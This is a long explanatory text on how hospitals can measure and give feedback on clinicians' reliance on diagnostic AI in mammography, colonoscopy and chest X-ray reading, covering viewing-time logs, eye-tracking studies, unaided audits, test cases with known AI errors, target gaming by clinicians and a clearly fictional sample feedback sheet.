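Agreement and override rates describe a clinician's answers, but not how carefully the clinician looked before giving them. Viewing time is the time a clinician spends looking at the images or the AI output, and hospital software already logs some of it. If a radiologist begins signing off AI-negative scans in half the time, she may have stopped checking them, but her manager can seldom establish this from the logs.

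### What the logs and eye trackers record

Most hospitals can calculate the time from order to report, since the request and the signed report are both timestamped. This time includes waits for the scanner and in the reading queue, as well as dictation, so viewing the images may be a small fraction of it. The triage software for pulmonary embolism, for example, could have shortened this time without any radiologist reading faster.

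The time an examination is open on screen is a closer measure, and image-viewing software can log it in routine work. But it includes time the radiologist spends answering the phone, helping a colleague or dictating. It also depends on when timing starts and stops. In a breast-screening experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the mean time was 21 seconds without AI and 13 seconds with it. An earlier study had found 63 seconds without AI and 72 with it. The times in the newer experiment may be shorter because they covered only the decision whether to flag the examination, not the description of any findings, and because readers saw no previous mammograms. The researchers knew of no difference in method that would explain why AI sped up their readers but slowed down those in the earlier study.

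In colonoscopy, the nearest equivalent to viewing time is withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist takes to draw the instrument out while inspecting the bowel. Norway's national registry rounds it to the nearest minute and includes any time spent removing polyps, so an endoscopist who finds more polyps will seem to have looked for longer.

Some software logs how long the AI's marks are open, or when the cursor hovers over them. But a radiologist can take in a mark at a glance, or leave it open while looking elsewhere. Marks that are always displayed leave no log of use. The data can also be too coarse, as in the pulmonary embolism study, where every hover counted as one minute.

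Only an eye tracker records where the reader is looking. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes one that sits in front of the screen, shines two infrared lights at the reader's eyes and calculates gaze position from the reflections. Software then identifies fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Eye tracking requires extra equipment and analysis, so it suits test sessions better than daily work.

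Even a perfect record of where a reader looked would not show whether they noticed what was there. Researchers therefore divide missed cancers into search errors, where the reader never looked at the lesion; recognition errors, where the reader looked too briefly to register it; and decision errors, where the reader looked for some time and dismissed it. The boundary between recognition and decision errors is a cut-off in viewing time, so it is partly a convention. AuntMinnieEurope's *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing* describes radiologists looking at AI suggestions, through them, beyond them or actively against them. Total viewing time would not distinguish these patterns.

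### The Nottingham study

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 at least six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system marked any region it scored 10 or higher on a scale from 0 to 100. The reference standard was biopsy results or three years of follow-up.

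The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 examinations without cancer.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity, normal cases with false AI marks | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
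| Fixation length, normal cases with false AI marks | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 10 unaided and between 5 and 6 with AI. All four differences were statistically significant. The researchers said in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, that correct AI output did not change the readers' fixations. Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as a sign that readers put less effort into searching when the AI failed to mark the right area.

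That is probably only part of the explanation. Over a 30-second reading, the change in fixation rate means about 13 fixations instead of 14, which seems too small to account for the loss of nearly half the cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

The improvement on false marks is surprising, since a false mark should tempt readers into a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read it unaided. With AI, the same mammogram carried three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and only two readers marked anything. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance. If so, they were relying on the AI here too, and it happened to help.

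The order of the sessions might also explain the results. Every reader did the unaided session first, so anything that made them more reluctant to recall women in the second session would have both lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. The AI is the most likely cause of such a shift, but varying the order could have ruled out familiarity with the test. The readers also had little experience with the AI, which came from a single vendor.

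### The Dutch study

A year earlier, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. Twelve radiologists from ten institutions read 150 screening mammograms, half of which contained cancer, with and without a different AI system.

| | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | <0.001 |
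| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Share of breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |

With AI support, readers had a higher area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case. Their total reading time hardly changed, but they spent an extra second on the real lesions and looked at about a seventh less of the breast. According to Gommers, quoted by RSNA, they moved faster through examinations with low AI scores and took a second look at those with high scores. A department that logged only average reading time would have missed these changes.

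### How both results can be true

Both studies are consistent with readers looking where the AI points and paying less attention to the rest of the image. This helps when the AI points at the cancer and harms when it does not, so the overall result depends on how many cancers the AI misses.

Suppose that a correct mark raises a reader's chance of finding a cancer by 10 percentage points, while a missing mark lowers it by the 32 points found in Nottingham. If the AI misses 10 of 100 cancers, the reader gains 9 cancers and loses about 3. If it misses 35 of 100, as in the Nottingham test set, she gains 6 or 7 and loses 11. The break-even point is an AI that misses about 24% of cancers. (The 10 points are an assumption, and the real gain would vary with the reader and the case.)

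The Dutch readers were on the favourable side of that line. Their AI outperformed them even when they had its help, as the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe pointed out in an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Wolfe thought they could have trusted it more. That is reasonable advice for a reader who knows only that the AI is usually right, but following it would also make the AI's occasional misses more dangerous.

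Cancers made up half of the Dutch test set and two-thirds of the Nottingham one, far more than the figure of about 0.4% that Wolfe gives for North American screening (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* tested this directly in mammography. Radiologists reading a cancer-rich set without AI had much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity than the original screening readers had on the same examinations.

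The AI was also wrong on 28 of the 60 Nottingham cases. Readers who noticed this may have trusted it less than they would trust a system that had been right for months. In practice, the fall for an individual missed cancer could therefore be larger than 32 points, though such cancers would be far less common. Experiments that did make targets rare are consistent with this. *The message matters*, a study of computer prompts in low-prevalence search, cites earlier work in which observers missed more cancers after a failed prompt than with no prompts.

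### Does a short viewing time mean over-reliance?

An expert who clears an easy, normal mammogram in ten seconds might have been just as quick without AI. Her speed fits the findings of Jiang, Trieu and colleagues (2026) in *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty*. They tracked the eye movements of 20 readers on 60 mammograms whose difficulty they knew from the answers of at least 73 radiologists. Fixations were shortest on cases that were easy for both radiologists and AI, second-shortest on cases that were hard only for the AI, and longest on cases that were hard for both.

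A tired reader might also spend ten seconds on a difficult scan and miss a cancer that the AI had missed too. In the log this would look like over-reliance, but the reader might have made the same mistake without the AI. *Why we still miss breast cancers* lists fatigue, time pressure, multitasking and phone messages among the causes of missed findings, and illustrates them with a mammogram that a radiologist read as normal on a particularly busy day. Tiredness can also lengthen a reading, so that someone who stares at a scan for a minute without taking it in seems careful.

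False alerts make reading time misleading in the other direction. In Nottingham, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no AI marks to 34 seconds with four or more, counting both correct and false marks. A reader who spends nine extra seconds working out that a mark is false has relied on the AI appropriately. Another could spend the same nine seconds on the mark and recommend an unnecessary recall because of it. Judged by time, both would look more careful than a colleague who correctly dismissed the mark at once.

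The Nottingham gaze data have the same problem. Readers looked less intently at cancers the AI had missed and did worse, but they also looked more briefly at normal cases with false marks and did better. Neither viewing time nor gaze can therefore show whether a decision was right.

Low prevalence makes a list of fast readings even less useful for finding individual errors. At a prevalence of 0.4%, 10,000 screening examinations contain 40 cancers, and an AI with 90% sensitivity misses 4 of them. If a department reviewed the fastest tenth of its readings, at most 4 of those 1,000 readings would contain a cancer that the AI had missed.

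Viewing time is more useful for comparing a reader with herself. Before introducing AI, a department could record her usual time on ordinary normal examinations, then look for a lasting fall on similar examinations that the AI marks as negative. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane advises trainees to learn to notice when they speed up, because automation bias is "invisible from the inside". A log could help them notice. But faster reading is also one of the main reasons for buying AI. The 38% time saving in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* came with 7% lower sensitivity and 28% higher specificity. Like a rising agreement rate, a fall in reading time justifies checking a sample of her cases but proves little about her. A careless label in the log could also matter later if a lawyer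 obtained it.

### Testing clinicians without AI

Two other measures assess what the clinician finds, regardless of how long it takes. One is periodic reading without AI, which shows whether unaided performance has changed since the AI was introduced. The fullest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the live video. The main quality measure for colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

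*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it afterwards. The same 19 endoscopists performed both sets of procedures, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

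Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex left the result almost unchanged. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI made endoscopists less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. They also cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI.

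However, the study did not measure motivation or attention, and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 of the study's colonoscopies before they introduced AI and 1,382 afterwards. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that the adjustment did not capture, and the researchers did not know why doctors had ordered the procedure for more than a third of all patients. The endoscopists may also have hurried, but the researchers did not have the withdrawal times that would have helped to check this.

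The detection rate with AI adds to the doubt. At 25.3%, it was higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but lower than the original unaided rate of 28.4%. If lost skill were the whole explanation, using the AI might have restored more of the loss. A change in the patients or the pace of work would lower both rates from those months. Hospitals could also be misled if they compared the tool only with AI-free days after its introduction, because it seems to help by that measure but not against the earlier baseline. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it does not prove that the AI did harm.

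Later studies have not reproduced the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp that the endoscopist estimated at 5 mm or more.

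| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval included a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss slightly smaller than the one in Poland. For the less experienced endoscopists, two years of ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of these seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

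Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may occur only while endoscopists are switching between AI and no AI, as in Poland, and may fade once the AI is gone. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* is some evidence against that. It followed AI-assisted and unaided procedures side by side after a hospital introduced AI, with 2,356 matched patients in each group. Unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists with high detection rates continued to improve without AI, while those with low rates stayed about the same. But the study ran for three years, so general experience may again have masked a loss. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), a smaller Polish study of six trainees, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. These results make a large and lasting loss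 of skill less likely than the first Polish study suggested, though a temporary one remains possible.

A hospital running its own check would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. For an individual endoscopist with 100 in each period, chance alone would produce differences of about 6 points in either direction. In the Norwegian trial, one experienced endoscopist went from 36.1% to 28.5% and another from 14.3% to 27.7%, but neither change should be given much weight. Sánchez, who proposes periodic unaided audits, concedes that nobody yet knows how often to hold them or how small a change they could detect.

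Patients may also lose a benefit when the AI is switched off. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, in which AI raised detection regardless of the endoscopist's skill. Sánchez reports that readers in the MASAI breast-screening trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it.

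Radiology can avoid most of this drawback because images can be stored. Radiologists can do the unaided test on stored cases, or they can read a live scan and record an opinion before seeing the AI's output. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which detection fell when people merely expected AI support. A radiologist who knows that she will see the AI's output after a live scan may therefore not read as she would alone. Stored cases with no AI output to follow are a better test of unaided reading, although she will know that no patient depends on her answer.

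### Test cases with known AI errors

An unaided test shows what clinicians can do alone, but not whether they will reject wrong AI output. To test that, a department needs cases in which it knows the AI was wrong. Clinicians read these cases once without AI and again with it, weeks apart, as in Nottingham. The important results are how many cancers they find when the AI has missed them, and how many normal cases they clear when the AI has wrongly flagged them. Including cases that the AI got right makes its errors harder to guess and also shows under-reliance.

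Researchers can also plant the errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* mentions a Milan study in which radiologists followed deliberately incorrect recommendations in around a third of cases. Planted errors are easy to produce in any number but may be cruder than real ones, and a clinician who rejects an absurd suggestion might still miss a plausible one. Real errors from the department's own system are better. No department should show false output to a clinician who is making a decision about a current patient.

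Real errors are scarce, however. With a cancer rate of 0.4% and an AI that misses one cancer in ten, a screening service will have about one AI-missed cancer in every 2,500 examinations. Collecting 14, the number in the Nottingham set, would take roughly 35,000 examinations plus follow-up to identify the cancers, so small departments would have to pool their cases.

Reading the cases takes comparatively little time. Each reader needs about an hour to read 60 mammograms twice, at half a minute per reading. But 14 missed cancers are too few to rank individuals, because a reader who finds 70% of such cancers in the long run could easily find between 7 and 12 of them. Ten readers provide 140 readings, which is enough for a useful estimate of how the group responds to this set of cases.

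The set also needs renewing, because readers remember cases and vendors update their software. In an editorial on the Nottingham study quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends regularly testing the AI on a separate set of cases representative of the institution's patients. She warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may overlook a change in performance after an update. This separate set could also supply new errors for the readers' test.

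### Costs and what to tell staff

| Measure | Main cost | What staff should know |
|---|---|---|
| Time from order to report | Very little, as the timestamps exist | That it mostly reflects waiting and workflow |
| Time with the examination or AI marks open | Access to the logs and an analyst's time | What the software logs, who sees it and for what purpose |
| Eye tracking | Equipment, set-up for each reader and specialist analysis | Everything about the session except the researchers' hypothesis |
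| Reading without AI | Reading time, and possibly missed findings if done on live patients | When the AI is off and how the department will use the results |
| Cases with known AI errors | Finding and confirming the cases, plus about an hour per reader | That some AI outputs are wrong, but not which or how many |

Telling staff about a test can change the result. Readers who know that some outputs are wrong will probably check more carefully than usual, so their score is closer to the best they can do than to their usual practice. If they still miss many cancers after such a warning, the department should take the problem seriously. A good score is less reassuring, because they may be less careful in routine work.

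Secret testing would give more natural results, but staff who discovered it would have good reason to distrust the next measurement. Withholding the answers until the end of the session preserves most of the test's value. Routine logs don't need any secrecy. A radiologist who knows that software times her readings might leave scans open longer, which would spoil the data, but that is another reason not to judge her by the logs.

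## Designing feedback that improves practice

Audit and feedback means measuring a professional's practice over a period and giving them the results. Researchers have tested it in hundreds of randomised trials, most often on prescribing and test-ordering, so applying the findings to clinicians' use of AI involves some guesswork.

Cochrane's systematic review *Audit and feedback* includes 292 randomised studies from searches up to June 2020. In the 177 studies that compared feedback with no feedback on yes-or-no measures of practice, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. At that rate, doctors who had followed a guideline in 60 of 100 cases would follow it in about 63. The mean, which gives larger studies more weight, was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). A quarter of the measured practices improved by 8.6 points or more, while another quarter stayed the same or got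 worse.

Feedback alone may achieve less than this. More than half of the study arms also included education for clinicians, and effects were larger in studies that combined feedback with more forms of support. The reviewers judged 113 of the studies to have a high risk of bias.

### Which features help

Cochrane used two kinds of evidence to explain the variation. Head-to-head trials randomise clinicians to different versions of feedback, so a difference in results probably comes from the version. Exploratory meta-regressions compare trials that used a feature with trials that did not. The reviewers adjusted for baseline performance and the number of additional interventions, but the trials may have differed in other ways. For example, a hospital that can find a respected colleague to deliver feedback may also be better run.

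| Feature | Kind of evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Some comparison with peers, rather than none | Head-to-head trials | Supported |
| Help in identifying and acting on high-priority items | Head-to-head trials | Supported |
| Individual rather than team data | Exploratory regression | Larger effect |
| Comparison with top peers or a benchmark | Exploratory regression | Larger effect |
| A local champion whom the recipient knows | Exploratory regression | Larger effect |
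| Interactive delivery | Exploratory regression | Larger effect |
| An action plan, and help in using the feedback | Exploratory regression | Larger effect |
| Comparison with the average of all peers | Exploratory regression | No significant effect |
| Number of indicators | Exploratory regression | No significant effect |
| Repeated delivery | Exploratory regression | Smaller effect |

The last result surprised the reviewers. An earlier version of the review, with 140 trials, had linked repeated feedback to larger effects, as *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* notes. Researchers may choose repeated feedback for habits they expect to be hard to change, in which case the repetition does no harm. But clinicians may also stop reading reports that look the same every month. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations,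 so it is a weak reason to send feedback only once. It does suggest that a department shouldn't expect each new report to add to the effect of the last.

### Applying them to reliance

In prescribing, the desired practice is usually clear. An auditor can count every antibiotic for a common cold as a mistake and hope to bring the number close to zero. An override may be a mistake or may prevent one, and the right number depends on how often the AI is wrong:

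ideal override rate for positive outputs = wrong positive outputs ÷ all positive outputs

The ideal override rate is the share of the AI's flags that are wrong, and it depends on how common the disease is among the patients, even if the AI's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, about 11% of flags are wrong if 30% of patients have the disease, 33% if 10% have it, and 85% if only 1% do. A radiologist who reads emergency scans and a colleague who reads screening scans should therefore have very different override rates. Even a reader who matches the ideal rate may be rejecting correct flags and accepting incorrect ones.

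Individual data are useful because a department average doesn't show whether a particular radiologist tends to dismiss correct flags. But one person's rates are noisy, so her feedback should consist mainly of her own cases.

A department that compares clinicians with top peers needs a sensible way to choose those peers. If it chose those who agreed most with the AI, it would hold up the least critical readers as models. Peer rankings, which Penda Health used at its primary care clinics in Kenya, can also reward luck when there are few cases. If 20 equally skilled radiologists each override the AI ten times, with a 70% chance of being right each time, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be right nine or ten times and look like an expert. Giving everyone the same test cases makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the luck.

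The local champion should be a colleague who reads the same kinds of scan and whose judgement the radiologist already respects. Someone who campaigned to buy the AI is a poor choice, because they have a reason to prefer that radiologists agree with it.

Discussing the feedback with the radiologist matters more here than in many audits because the log doesn't record why she overrode the AI. She may have rejected a flag because the same scar appeared on an older scan that the AI didn't use. A conversation can reveal her reason, and it may also reveal a fault in the software.

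An action plan has to specify what to do and when. A clinician could follow "Before you reject a nodule flag, compare the marked area with the previous X-ray" the next morning, but "Be more careful with the AI" is too vague because it doesn't specify an action or a time.

Cochrane also found that feedback had larger effects where baseline performance was low. If radiologists reject most false flags in test cases but miss many of the nodules that the AI misses, the department should focus its feedback on the missed nodules.

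### Targets that make reliance worse

If a hospital rewarded agreement with the AI, it would reward clinicians for accepting the AI's errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the perfect reader could raise her agreement rate from 94.5% to 100% by accepting all 55 errors. She would then be deferring to the AI in the cases where her own judgement was most valuable.

A manager worried about automation bias might instead require overrides in at least 15% of cases. In the same example, even the perfect reader would have to reject 95 correct outputs to reach the target. She would probably choose borderline findings, where a colleague would struggle to prove her wrong. Patients could still have unnecessary scans or missed disease.

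Rewarding only correct overrides can also mislead. If a clinician is scored on the share of her overrides that prove right, she can most easily raise her score by overriding only when she is certain. She would then accept wrong outputs that she doubted but was not certain about. A department can guard against this by looking at both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, since deferring in doubtful cases would lower relative self-reliance.

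A minimum viewing time is even easier to meet without improving anything, because a radiologist can leave an X-ray open while she answers an email.

### What happened when endoscopists were timed

The closest test of feedback on time comes from colonoscopy, where interest in withdrawal time grew out of a correlation. In *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy*, endoscopists with longer mean withdrawal times found advanced neoplasia (the more dangerous growths) in 6.4% of patients, compared with 2.6% for their faster colleagues. The extra time may help, or careful endoscopists may be both slower and better. NEJM Journal Watch asked whether long times were "simply markers for more-thorough mucosal examinations".

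*Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008) describes a US hospital that asked all 42 of its endoscopists to spend at least 7 minutes on withdrawal. Over 23,910 colonoscopies, compliance rose from 65% to almost 100%, but detection did not increase from its starting level of 0.48 polyps per colonoscopy. The study had no control group and did not record what endoscopists did with the extra time. Some may have just waited until 7 minutes had passed, and others may have needed only a few more seconds to comply.

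The result was very different at a Swiss university hospital, where researchers timed seven gastroenterologists without their knowledge and then told them about the timing. NEJM Journal Watch reports that withdrawal time and adenoma detection both rose significantly. *Endoscopy Unit Level Interventions to Improve Adenoma Detection Rate* (Arora, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) gives the detection rates as 21.4% before and 36% after. The gastroenterologists' median withdrawal time for procedures without treatment was only 4.5 minutes at the start, so they had plenty of room to improve. But the second phase included just 203 colonoscopies, and the gastroenterologists may have changed more than their speed once they knew someone was watching.

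Arora and colleagues combined five such before-and-after studies, covering 40 endoscopists, and estimated that monitoring withdrawal time multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 1.35 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.96). That would raise a detection rate of 25% to about 31%, but the interval also includes a small fall. Another reason for caution is that the review's table lists the same pair of detection rates, 21.4% and 36%, for two of the timing studies, which may be a copying error.

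The evidence is firmer for report cards, which show endoscopists several measures of their work, usually next to their peers' results. Across 15 studies, the odds ratio for detection was 1.28 (1.13 to 1.45). Only two were randomised, though, and their results differed. In the larger trial, with 833 endoscopists, detection differed by 1 percentage point between groups. In the smaller, with 11 endoscopists, detection was 20.3% with a weekly report card and 10.8% without. That card included both withdrawal time and detection, so the trial cannot show which measure mattered.

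A larger trial in England distinguished withdrawal time from polyp detection more clearly. Catlow, Sharp and colleagues (2024), in *Nationally Automated Colonoscopy Performance Feedback Increases Polyp Detection*, randomised 36 endoscopy centres with 541 endoscopists. For nine months, endoscopists at 19 centres received a monthly email with their polyp count, a comparison with minimum and aspirational standards, their withdrawal time, a personal action plan and contact details for a local lead who could help. Endoscopists at the other centres received their usual feedback.

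| During the nine months | With emails | Without emails |
|---|---|---|
| Mean polyps per 100 colonoscopies, adjusted for patient mix | 107 | 98 |
| Colonoscopies with at least one polyp | 48.1% | 43.8% |
| Use of a drug that relaxes the bowel | 38.9% | 27.6% |
| Mean withdrawal time | 4.9 min | 5.4 min |

The first row shows the main outcome. After statistical adjustment, the relative difference was 7%, which was not significant (95% confidence interval −1% to 14%). The share of colonoscopies with a polyp was 10% higher in relative terms, which was significant, but the researchers did not adjust that measure for patient mix. Withdrawal time did not differ significantly between the groups, and both averages were below the national recommendation.

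The endoscopists changed their prescribing, which takes a moment, rather than slowing down, which is difficult on an overbooked list. The emails recommended asking an assistant to time the withdrawal, but most of the endoscopists who answered a later questionnaire had not done so. Longer inspection probably didn't cause the improvement in detection.

Catlow and colleagues conclude that the improvements did not last after the emails stopped, but the evidence for this is weak. In the following three months, the adjusted polyp count was still 9% higher in the email group. Because there were fewer procedures in that period, the confidence interval was wide (−6% to 23%), so the effect may have continued or disappeared.

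Longer inspection can improve adenoma detection. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* cites a trial that randomised 1,027 patients to a minimum withdrawal time of 9 or 6 minutes and found adenomas in 36.6% of the 9-minute group and 27.1% of the 6-minute group. But *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that strong performers reach high detection rates quickly, while weaker ones need 11 to 14 minutes. Endoscopists who already take their time may not respond to feedback. In *The Effect of Midyear Report Cards on Colonoscopy Quality Measures* (2019), withdrawal times averaged over 9 minutes from the start and did not rise significantly over five years of report cards.

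Feedback on where to look may be more useful than feedback on how long to look. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a multicentre randomised trial in Japan in which prompts directed endoscopists to the edges of the screen during the procedure. Adenoma detection rose without any increase in withdrawal time. A radiology department could similarly tell a reader that the nodules she misses tend to be behind the collarbone, instead of telling her to spend ten more seconds on every X-ray.

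Endoscopists can game detection targets too. They can meet an adenoma detection target by finding one adenoma and then searching less carefully for others, a habit that Catlow and colleagues call "one-and-done". To avoid this, their trial counted up to five polyps per colonoscopy. But counting polyps gives endoscopists an incentive to remove harmless ones from the lower bowel. The researchers found no sign that the emails had increased this, and only 2 of the 93 endoscopists in the email group who answered the questionnaire described a gaming strategy. People may be reluctant to admit to gaming, however. The endoscopists also had no pay or promotion at stake in the trial, so a target tied to a bonus could lead to more gaming.

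### How many cases one clinician's figure needs

Imagine that a radiologist's report shows 6 overrides in 20 AI-positive cases, or 30%. The Wilson formula gives the range of long-run rates that are reasonably compatible with this result:

95% interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.30, *n* is 20 and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 15% to 52%, so her long-run rejection rate could be anywhere from about one flag in seven to one in two.

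The table shows how the interval narrows as cases accumulate for a radiologist who sees 20 flags a month and for one who sees 5.

| Overrides | 95% interval | Time at 20 flags a month | Time at 5 flags a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 15% to 52% | 1 month | 4 months |
| 30 of 100 | 22% to 40% | 5 months | 20 months |
| 60 of 200 | 24% to 37% | 10 months | 40 months |

To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30% from a known department rate of 20%, the department needs about 140 flags per radiologist. Collecting them would take seven months for the busier radiologist and more than two years for the other. In two years the vendor may update the software, so the second radiologist's rate would combine her use of two different versions. Smaller differences take much longer to detect. Even with enough cases, about two in every 40 radiologists with identical habits would fall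 outside the 95% range by chance.

For uncommon findings such as pulmonary embolism, the department should calculate override rates only for the group, because some radiologists will never see enough flags and individual rates are mostly noise. In the pulmonary embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, the AI flagged about 5,800 scans over several years, an average of 15 for each of the 389 radiologists. Even if only half of them ever read a scan with an AI result, the average would be about 30.

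The success rate of the radiologist's overrides is the most interesting figure but also the least reliable. If 4 of her 6 overrides proved right, the 95% interval for her long-run success rate is 30% to 90%, so she could be improving on the AI or doing worse than if she had accepted every flag.

### A sample feedback sheet

This fictional sheet therefore focuses on cases. It covers chest X-rays that Dr M read from January to March, with follow-up to the end of December. It goes only to her and a colleague she has agreed to discuss it with. In the real version, each case letter would link to the image.

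**Missed findings**

| Case | Your report | AI output | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No nodule | No mark | CT in October: 9 mm cancer behind the left collarbone |
| B | No nodule | Mark in the right lower lung | CT in May: 14 mm cancer at the mark |

**Your decisions when the AI marked a nodule or you added one**

| | You were right | The AI was right | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags you rejected (6) | 3, including case D | 1, case B | 2 |
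| Nodules you added (3) | 2, including case C | 1 | 0 |

You accepted the other 14 flags. CT confirmed a nodule in 12 of these patients and found none in 2. These numbers are too small to compare with your colleagues' rates.

**Viewing time**

| Case | Difficulty | Time open | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hard: 2 of 6 colleagues found the nodule | 48 s | Missed |
| B | Moderate: 5 of 6 found the nodule | 19 s | Missed |
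| C | Hard: 2 of 6 found the nodule | 44 s | Found |
| D | Easy: 6 of 6 rejected the false mark | 12 s | False mark rejected |

**One suggestion**

Before rejecting a nodule flag, it helps to compare the marked area with the patient's previous X-ray, if there is one. In case B, the shadow was absent two years earlier.

The missed findings come first because they matter most to patients and because head-to-head trials support helping recipients identify high-priority items. Dr M should see each image unmarked before the software outlines the nodule. Once she knows where a cancer is, it will look more obvious than it did in January, so seeing the unmarked image first gives her a fairer chance to judge her own decision.

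To rate the difficulty of the cases, six colleagues read the same X-rays without knowing the outcome. The department mixes in other X-rays, most of them normal, so that nobody can assume there is something to find. Colleagues should read A and C without the AI's output, because the task there is to find an unmarked nodule, and should see the AI's mark for B and D. Six readers are too few for a precise rating, but they give Dr M a comparison with her peers that doesn't depend on her small number of cases. Almost everyone finds case A difficult. Most of her colleagues accept the mark in case B, so case B is a better subject for personal feedback.

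The clinician's average time of 31 seconds across the four cases isn't useful feedback. She spent longest on case A and still missed the cancer, while 12 seconds were enough for case D. She read case B quickly and got it wrong, so she and her colleague might ask whether something interrupted her.

The sheet sorts overrides by whether the clinician or the AI proved right, so that clinicians are not praised simply for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. Unresolved cases go in the "not yet known" column, so that the department does not count them as successes or failures. Many may stay there for a long time, since few patients have a CT scan after a normal report. A wrongly rejected cancer is likely to be found eventually, but a harmless shadow may never appear in the records again. The resolved cases will therefore tend to make Dr M's rejections look less accurate than they were.

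The feedback includes the 14 accepted flags because a list of overrides alone would suggest that departing from the AI was the only risk. Without a record of the clinician's opinion before seeing the AI's output, the department can't tell whether accepting the two flags that CT did not confirm reflected over-reliance.

The only suggestion is to check an old X-ray. It was kept easy because the endoscopists in the English trial took up the easier change. The suggestion rests largely on a single missed cancer, which is weak evidence of a habit, but the check is quick and sensible even if case B was a one-off. Dr M's colleague can draft the suggestion, since Cochrane found no significant benefit from developing plans jointly, but Dr M should be able to explain why it wouldn't work.

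### When to give the feedback

*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* reports the suggestion that timely feedback on specific actions probably helps most. Such feedback is easy to give when the department already knows the right answer. For example, it can show readers the answers immediately after a session with test cases, while they still remember what they were thinking.

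In routine reading, the AI's output is available immediately, but the correct diagnosis is usually not yet known. An alert that the radiologist's report disagrees with the AI can still help the current patient if it arrives before she signs the report or soon enough for her to correct it. The alert should identify a particular area for her to check. If the software instead records each disagreement as an error, it rewards her for agreeing with the AI, whether or not the AI is right.

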